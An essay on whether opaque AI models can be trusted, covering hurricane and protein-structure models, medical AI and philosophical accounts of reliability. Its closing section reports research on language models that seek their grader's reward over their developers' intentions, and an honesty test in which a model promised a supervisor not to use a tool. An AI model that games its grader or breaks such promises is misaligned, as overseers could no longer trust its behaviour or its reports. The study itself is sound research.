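The rival explanation becomes viable again if its variables can be redefined. Knowing that the first pair matches and that the answer is 1 is enough to work out whether the second pair matches, so each explanation's variables are combinations of the other's. Geiger and colleagues show that each explanation can count as a faithful translation of the other if a coordinated change to several variables is allowed to count as a change to one. Philosophers have raised a more extreme version of this worry, that with enough freedom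 in the translation, almost any physical object would carry out almost any computation.

The test therefore depends on limits to what may count as a part. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal that explanations should satisfy several complementary criteria. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither guarantees that only one explanation will remain. It is also unclear how the problem changes with network size, because a large network has far more possible parts to choose from, but a complicated task also gives researchers many more ways to catch a wrong explanation.

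Inspecting a model is still much better than judging it by its forecasts. A researcher can change the same network a million times and restore it after each trial, whereas someone testing an account of the tides can't dredge a harbour a million times. These trials can rule out most wrong answers about what mechanism the network uses, even if a few equivalent ones remain.

Experimenting on a network is much less help in showing whether the world works in the same way. Suppose astronomers trained a network on a real planet's past positions and showed, with every intervention they could think of, that it predicts by continuing an ellipse. They would understand the network, but to find out whether a force holds the planet in its orbit, they would have to study the planet, for example by watching what happens when another body passes close to it.

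## Predictive models in use in weather, biology and medicine

Weather forecasters, drug chemists and doctors use opaque models, whose users cannot follow how they get from input to output. Unlike researchers who train networks in artificial worlds, they have no complete list of the true rules to check a model against. But they often know what should happen in an unusual case, such as a hurricane without water vapour or a drug molecule whose binding site is already full. Researchers have used such cases to test what the models' success depends on.

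### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

In early October 2026, conventional forecasting models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

DeepMind's model had done well for months, so luck with one storm is unlikely to explain its success. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better than any other public model. At five days, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30%, even though the centre's forecasters already use the model. On wind strength, it was about level with the centre, and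 a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

A physics-based weather model divides the air into boxes and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes. An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, then repeats the step on its own output. Google DeepMind trained its network on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the network's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

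Meteorologists had thought that good forecasts of a storm's strength needed a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it happen close to the storm's core. DeepMind's model forecasts strength accurately from data on a 28 km grid, and the company calls the reason for this "an open research question".

These forecasts still rely partly on physics. The networks are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most AI models also still start from conditions that a physics-based system has prepared (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). The networks' success is therefore poor evidence that forecasters could have done without the equations.

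### Artificial disturbances

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, had learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow which. They gave it situations unlike anything in its training data.

They began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the network would have changed this average, so at each step they subtracted the change that it makes to the undisturbed state:

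next state = network(current state) − [network(average) − average]

The average then stays constant, so anything that develops must come from a disturbance that the experimenters add. The effects of a local disturbance spread outward from its source in a realistic way, although the experimenters had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in the training prevented that.

One experiment started with an area of low pressure at a height of about 5 km and no wind around it. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind was twice as fast and had turned clockwise, and after six hours it was blowing around the low instead of into it. The Earth's rotation turns real winds in the same direction and over roughly the same time.

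In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the model's tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below normal pressure did not grow, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, a system that had grown before died away. Real hurricanes also need water vapour, because it releases heat when it condenses.

The wind experiment is the better evidence, because the network could hardly have learned from examples what happens to a deep low with no wind, which almost never occurs outside the tropics. The dry-air result is weaker because a network could learn from ordinary weather that storms do not grow in dry air, without representing anything about heat. Still, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with textbook accounts rather than with the same experiments on a physics-based model, so they could show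 only that the behaviour was roughly right.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A network could behave realistically in moderate conditions and still fail in extreme ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, another AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed from its training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms. They trained new networks from scratch on the remaining data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, which in these data have pressures below 970 hPa.

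The networks failed to forecast the strongest storms. Their predicted storms stopped strengthening near the highest intensity in the training data, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already past that limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken. Networks trained without a random quarter of the data, but with all the strong storms, did about as well as fully trained ones, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

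The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Someone who checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data that left out the strong storms of only one ocean. These networks could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently by using what they had learned from the other ocean. So FourCastNet could forecast some strong storms in a new place if its training data included such storms elsewhere, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

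They also checked a physical law that holds closely in real hurricanes above the lowest layer of air. The inward pull of the low pressure balances the outward effects of the wind's circular path and the Earth's rotation:

inward pull = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. The training data satisfy this law, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. The fully trained networks violated it about as badly as those trained without strong storms. The fully trained networks still forecast the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well, so that success is not evidence that they had learned the balance of forces.

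*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than FourCastNet, including the type of network that DeepMind uses for hurricanes. It compared this network with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, DeepMind's network gave a higher probability than the ensemble to the places where the storm went. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately.

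The newer network did reproduce the tendency of storms with lower pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data, although the training had scored each quantity at each place separately. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not establish what mechanism the network learned. Matching this correlation is also easier than reproducing the balance of forces, because storms can be ranked correctly by wind and pressure even if the wind is wrong at every distance from their centres.

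Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share FourCastNet's limitation, but they retrained only that one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) suggests caution in generalizing. It describes a different kind of network, which generates realistic rainstorms. The most extreme storms were withheld from its training, yet it still produced many storms in the withheld range. Generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting which real storm will become extreme, so the two results don't contradict each other.

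This failure probably mattered little for the 2026 forecasts, since DeepMind had trained its model on decades of strong storms. It would matter a great deal for a storm stronger than any on record, because FourCastNet's wrong forecasts looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate hurricane. A physics-based model should do better on such a storm, because its equations apply at any wind speed, but Sun and colleagues did not test one in the same way.

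### Record-breaking heat

Other researchers have compared AI and physics-based models on record temperatures, and they disagree about which is better. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined all 162,751 cases in 2020 in which the temperature at a point on a global grid passed its previous maximum for that month. Most of the AI models tested were better than the European Centre's main physics-based model on average, but all were worse on the records. The further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

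Wessel and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in it gave a single forecast, and their makers had trained them to minimise the squared error. The best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 34°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 34 = 35.8°C

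If the temperature then reaches 40°C, this forecast is more than four degrees too low, even though the forecaster had the probabilities right. A single run of a physics-based model doesn't average over possible outcomes, so it will sometimes predict 40°C. The underestimates are therefore weak evidence that the AI models lack the right mechanism.

For a fairer test, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, using land temperatures from 2022. They found that 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one of DeepMind's models. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%, so most of that gap came from a bias forecasters can remove. But the AI models still beat the corrected ensemble on nearly all the other measures of extreme heat.

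On this test, the physics-based model did not do better. This result is consistent with FourCastNet's failure on strong storms. A record April temperature in one town is often ordinary somewhere else, so a network may have trained on many similar days, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed strong storms in every ocean from FourCastNet's training data.

### Protein structures and binding sites

Biologists had a similar success somewhat before weather forecasters did. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. AlphaFold 3 and several similar models also predict where a smaller molecule, such as a drug, will bind to a protein.

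Researchers usually count such a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms are within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions on average. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 is correct 80.5% of the time on a standard set of test cases, or 93.2% if the user specifies the right pocket in the protein. Docking, the older method, tries many positions and scores each with approximate physical forces. It is correct about 60% of the time with the pocket specified.

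AlphaFold 3 also outperformed docking in a real drug project. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods' predictions with then-unpublished structures of hundreds of new molecules bound to a coronavirus protein. On 489 of these molecules, AlphaFold 3 was correct about 70% of the time and docking 40%.

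Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether this success depends on the forces that hold a molecule in place. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and made three versions by replacing the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which leaves the binding pocket nearly bare. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and chemistry. They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, and also ran detailed physical simulations.

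| Pocket | Time ATP spends bound in the simulation | Where the four AI models put ATP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 61% | In the pocket |
| Nearly bare | 42% | In the pocket |
| Filled with bulky rings | 0% | In the pocket or close to it |
| Opposite chemistry | 0% | In the pocket |

Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of change to the proteins in 285 known complexes. For each kind of change, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

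The nearly bare pocket should not count against the models, because the simulation shows that ATP could still bind there fairly often. The other two changes are much stronger evidence against them, because a model that calculated positions from physical forces would not put a molecule where there is no room for it. But the models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket.

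The models' inputs and training help to explain the failure. Most of the models take in the sequences of related proteins as well as the protein itself, and a search for relatives of an altered protein will probably find the same ones as before. The training structures also come mostly from experiments in which the molecule did bind, so the models, like the taxi networks trained only on shortest routes, had few examples of failure.

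This matters fairly little if a chemist already has a molecule that binds and wants to see how it sits in the protein. Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 often placed molecules correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. In 20 cases a loop of the protein had swung open, and the model failed to predict the open loop in any of them.

The failure is more serious for someone choosing which molecules to make, since most candidates won't bind. Kim and colleagues used laboratory results for three other proteins to compare how well each method separates binders from non-binders. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen binder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binder, so guessing would give 50%.

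| Protein | Docking | AlphaFold 3's confidence | Boltz-2's estimate of binding strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ₂ receptor | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 77% | 61% | 68% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 71% | 46% | about 71% |

Docking, the more physical method, clearly beat AlphaFold 3 here, although it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to pick the molecules. Boltz-2 is also a neural network, but its developers trained part of it to predict how strongly molecules bind, and it did about as well as docking. AlphaFold 3's weakness therefore seems to come partly from what it was designed to do and not only from a lack of physics.

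Researchers also disagree about how well the models predict unfamiliar cases. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data. Kim and colleagues found no such link among their molecules. However, those molecules all bind to the same pocket, and the public databases already contained as many as 326 earlier structures from the project. The pocket was therefore probably familiar to the models, even though the molecules were new.

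### Pneumonia patients and X-rays

A well-known example of a model that predicted well for the wrong reason comes from medicine. In the 1990s researchers used the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to train several models to predict who would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that a more readable model, trained on the same records, had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

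Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If doctors send them home because of that prediction, 20% will die.

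The error would have been harmless to a hospital manager forecasting next year's deaths, but it was dangerous for the planned use because deciding who stays in hospital is an intervention. The researchers did not use the neural network because nobody could tell what other similar rules it contained.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues built a readable statistical model of pneumonia risk that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. It learned the same rule about asthma, but because the model was readable, doctors could see the rule and remove it. The comparison did not include a mechanistic model of pneumonia.

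Image classifiers can make a similar mistake. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. On new images from the same two systems, the network scored a random image with pneumonia higher than a random one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third system, the figure was 82%.

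Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell which of two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who knew only an image's source and guessed "pneumonia" for every image from the first system would have scored 86%. This method would not help a doctor at either place, because all of that doctor's patients come from the same hospital.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on infected patients' X-rays from some hospitals and healthy patients' X-rays from others. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that such networks classified new images from the same sources nearly perfectly but did much worse on images from elsewhere. The networks relied partly on text printed at the edges of the image and on how the patient was positioned. Again, there was no mechanistic model to compare them with, and the usual standard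 was a radiologist's opinion.

#### How things stood in 2025 and 2026

Doctors now have much better evidence that some opaque models help patients. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, an AI model scored the X-rays first, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

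Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. But results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings, many of which the screening had missed, were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

Clues in the X-rays about which hospital took them can't explain this result, because the women were assigned to groups at random. The trial does not show which features of an X-ray the model uses, or whether the model would work as well with other machines or in another population. These gaps matter little for a screening programme like Sweden's as long as its machines and population stay the same.

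Incidental cues were also still a problem in 2025, when Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft gave leading general-purpose models medical exam questions that came with images, then removed the images. The models still often chose the right answer, so their high scores had partly measured something other than the ability to read a scan. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### What observation in use can show

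Using a model in practice tests it under conditions that nobody had to think of in advance, which is a great advantage over a laboratory test. Images from the third hospital system revealed a problem that new images from the first two had not. Hurricanes also occur under combinations of wind, sea temperature and coastline that no experimenter would have devised.

Rare cases hardly affect such a record. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors doubled only at those points, its average error would rise by just 0.5%. The rarest events may not occur at all during the period observed. A storm that occurs on average once in a hundred years has about an 82% chance of being absent from a twenty-year record.

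Interventions appear in the record only if people make them as part of their work. Forecasters never remove the water vapour from a real hurricane, so years of excellent forecasts would not show whether a model handles vapour correctly. Chemists change molecules every day and measure what happens, so Kim and colleagues could compare the methods on molecules that don't bind.

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecast, but if hospitals had followed the pneumonia model, they would have sent asthma patients home. The error would then have shown up in the record, but only after some of those patients had died.

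## Whether a record of success is enough to trust an opaque model

A hospital considering an opaque model often has little evidence about it except its results on past patients. Some philosophers think such evidence can be enough if it is gathered properly. Others want models that doctors can understand, or separate evidence that the features the model responds to are connected with the disease. Arithmetic partly determines how much a record can show by itself.

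### The statistics of a track record

Suppose that a model has handled 1,000 patients without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − f)^1000

The chance of no failures in 1,000 trials falls to 5% when the failure rate f is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. A higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

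Whether a 0.3% failure rate is low enough depends on the use. A model that a health service runs a million times a year could have this record and still fail about 3,000 times a year. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, someone would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials may also not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 patients came from ten hospitals, and any failure of the model is caused by a hospital's scanner and affects every patient there. The record then amounts to ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of hospitals where the model fails is 26%.

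Most importantly, the bound applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the trials. Suppose the model always fails on patients with a condition that affects one person in 1,000. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 patients has it, so a clean record would be no surprise. The model's overall failure rate in this population is 0.1%, well within the bound. But at a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the condition, the model will fail 30% of the time.

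*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes ordinary ways the data distribution can change. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, richer people may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask about a rare disease. Developers often respond by retraining the model on newer data, but then the old record of success belongs to a different model. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because adding data sometimes makes a model less accurate.

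### Computational reliabilism

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed the best-known argument that people can trust a computation they cannot follow. They began with computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody has checked all its steps.

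They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Formanek ask for more than a record of correct outputs. As an example of agreement between models, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing local populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. Durán and Formanek take this as good reason to believe that the core of both models corresponds to the real timing. That seems too strong, since the simulations had the same starting conditions and could have shared a mistake. The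 agreement is better evidence that the predicted timing doesn't depend on the features in which the models differed.

Each source of evidence must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds, so a hospital could accept their account and still not know whether a particular model met its standard.

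In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and states that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted from people with no convictions. On new photographs it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised faces.

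Durán argues that this score gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because laws and social conditions determine who counts as one, and the network has no connection to any established knowledge about those laws and conditions. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested a simpler explanation for the score. The two groups of photographs came from different sources, and the people without convictions seemed to be smiling slightly more. If they are right, the network had the same fault as the one that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

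This example supports a modest version of computational reliabilism, but it also shows how broad the theory has become. Durán counts the use of scientific theories and causal knowledge among the signs of reliability, so applying his standard often requires knowing something about the target's mechanism, even if not about the inside of the model. He also prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning that the model would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) instead interprets the theory in terms of frequencies. People can estimate a frequency from a record alone, but because a propensity also covers cases that have not come up yet, they need some other reason to think that those will be like the rest.

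A model can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Hatherley objects that the theory often doesn't determine whether to trust the doctor or the model, because the answer depends on which patients one counts. Suppose a model is right about 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, while a doctor is right about 90% and 88%. If 80% of a hospital's patients are young, the model is right more often overall, by 92% to about 90%, but if 80% are old, the doctor is, by 88% to 83%. The hospital could use the model for the young and the doctor for the old here, but patients belong to many groups at once, and most records are too small to compare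 the model and the doctor in every group.

A recent proposal is to judge the doctor and the model together. A person and a model are complementary when they do better together than either does alone, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as one more sign of reliability. On this account, a reliable process gives people reasons to act on its output, but new information can defeat those reasons. This suits medicine because a doctor who trusts a model in general may still know something about the patient that the model doesn't.

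### Medicine without mechanisms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics who want medical AI to be explainable are asking for more than medicine usually provides. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Experienced doctors may also base their judgements on associations they can't put into words.

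London adds that treatments based on plausible mechanisms have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, believing that taking out more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in 1996 they stopped a trial early because those taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer than those taking a placebo. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this poor, careful testing matters more than an explanation.

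London also defends the accuracy of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, and thinks the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He recommends approving a model only for the tasks it has been tested on, comparing it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and continuing to check it afterwards.

The comparison with aspirin is fair only for models that have been tested in randomized trials. In a drug trial, doctors give the drug to patients chosen at random, so a difference in health between them and the other patients is evidence that the drug caused it. Most tests of a diagnostic model only compare its answers with stored records, which is much weaker evidence that using it will help patients. London's argument therefore supports the AI used in the Swedish breast-screening trial far more strongly than it supports a network that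 has only scored well on old X-rays.

### The case for models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models whose workings they can understand for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She objects to using a second program to explain an opaque model. The explanation can't match the model in every case, or the model would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

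She mainly argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

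COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is her best-known example. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
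3. of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A judge can see at once that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can take the charge into account. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know that. COMPAS's long list of inputs also leaves room for typing errors. If clerks enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

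However, COMPAS is weak evidence against neural networks. Experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, not because it is too complex. Rudin's evidence is also strongest for data that fit in a table. In 2018 she had not found a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, but nobody has since found a short list of rules that forecasts a hurricane's path as well as the best networks do. She considers a rule that would allow for such cases by banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That seems hard to object to, since it would show what a hospital or court gains by using the opaque model.

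A person can also understand how a model makes its predictions and still misunderstand what causes the outcomes. The three rules do not explain why young men are arrested more often, and a judge who mistook them for causes could make bad decisions. London worries that readable models encourage this mistake. The doctors could remove the asthma rule because they already knew about intensive care, but a similar rule about a less familiar disease might have seemed reasonable and stayed in the model.

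London has called a general preference for simpler, less accurate models a lethal prejudice, because patients may die from the extra errors. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer readable systems even to more accurate opaque ones. This preference matters because an accurate model cannot help patients if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a position between Rudin's and London's, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand what an opaque model does and improve the combined accuracy of doctor and model. In a review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

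### Matching transparency to the use

Part of this disagreement comes from treating transparency as one thing. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished between knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, in 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his computer got some divisions wrong because of a flaw in its Pentium chip. He could have understood his algorithm and every line of his code without discovering the flaw.

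People often know much more about how a neural network was trained than about how the trained network works. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes training as transparent in both its algorithm and its code, and the trained network as opaque at both levels. Knowing about the training can be enough to find a problem. Anyone who saw that pneumonia was much more common in one hospital system's X-rays than in the other's could have predicted that a network might learn to tell the two systems apart. But a patient can't learn the reason for a particular diagnosis from the training data.

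The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 paper that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan compares two image classifiers. One recognised skin cancer from photographs about as well as dermatologists did. Doctors already had plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the network could add to their understanding. The other predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth shape the face, but the classifier might equally have relied on grooming or camera angle, and there was little independent evidence to decide between these explanations.

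Sullivan is right that a readable model would not have settled what causes the differences between the faces. But opacity matters more in the skin-cancer case than she allows. Some of the classifier's developers later reported that it was more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them. Someone had to study the network to discover this, because independent evidence about moles could not have shown that it was responding to rulers.

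On another view, opacity does no harm if nobody relies on the model's output as knowledge. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that scientists can use a network's outputs to direct their attention to promising hypotheses, which they then justify in other ways. In 2021, for example, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one property of a mathematical knot, its signature, from several measurements of its geometry. The network did much better than chance, and the mathematicians arrived at a conjecture by checking which measurements mattered most. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture, and proved the new version, and the proof is valid regardless of where the idea came from.

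This works well when people can test a suggestion cheaply and conclusively. It protects less against what a model leaves out. If chemists make only the hundred molecules that a network ranks highest, they will soon learn which ones fail, but they won't find a better drug that it ranked ten-thousandth. Duede's argument also doesn't cover a doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis before anyone can check it.

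### What knowledge of mechanism adds

Knowing a model's mechanism gives people grounds for expecting its success to continue or stop in cases they haven't tried, which a record of success doesn't cover. For example, in 1971 John Vane found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and swelling. Some prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, which explained why aspirin can cause ulcers and gave reason to expect the same of other drugs that work this way.

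Researchers later found that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so the effect lasts as long as the platelet does, about ten days. A surgeon who knows this can predict that a patient who took aspirin yesterday may bleed more than usual, even if today's blood test finds no aspirin. The older evidence still had value. Around 1950, two decades before Vane's discovery, Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, was recommending aspirin against heart attacks because he had noticed that his patients bled more easily when they took it.

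For an opaque model, people need to understand both how the model works and how the thing it models works. Someone who knows that a network relies on text printed at the edge of an X-ray can predict that it will fail when a hospital changes its labels. But predicting what will happen to asthma patients who go home requires knowledge of pneumonia, which inspecting the model cannot provide. Either kind of knowledge may be mistaken, as with beta-carotene, so it is often most useful for suggesting which untried cases to test next.

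### The conduct of AI systems

Developers also rely on records of success when they judge whether an AI system will behave well, but good behaviour in tests can have more than one cause. Much of the training of current language models is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so passing more tests under that condition does not change the odds between the two explanations.

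#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two explanations. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure of reward-seeking is

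(rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and leadership opposes it) − (rate when leadership wants it and the grader opposes it)

A model that ignores both the grader and leadership should score about zero, one that follows the grader should score above zero, and one that follows leadership should score below it. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. A capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly if the prompt stated the grader's preference, so Højmark and colleagues did not state it there. They gave the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

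The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The behaviours tested were harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or leadership, or with an invented European law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

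In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without it.

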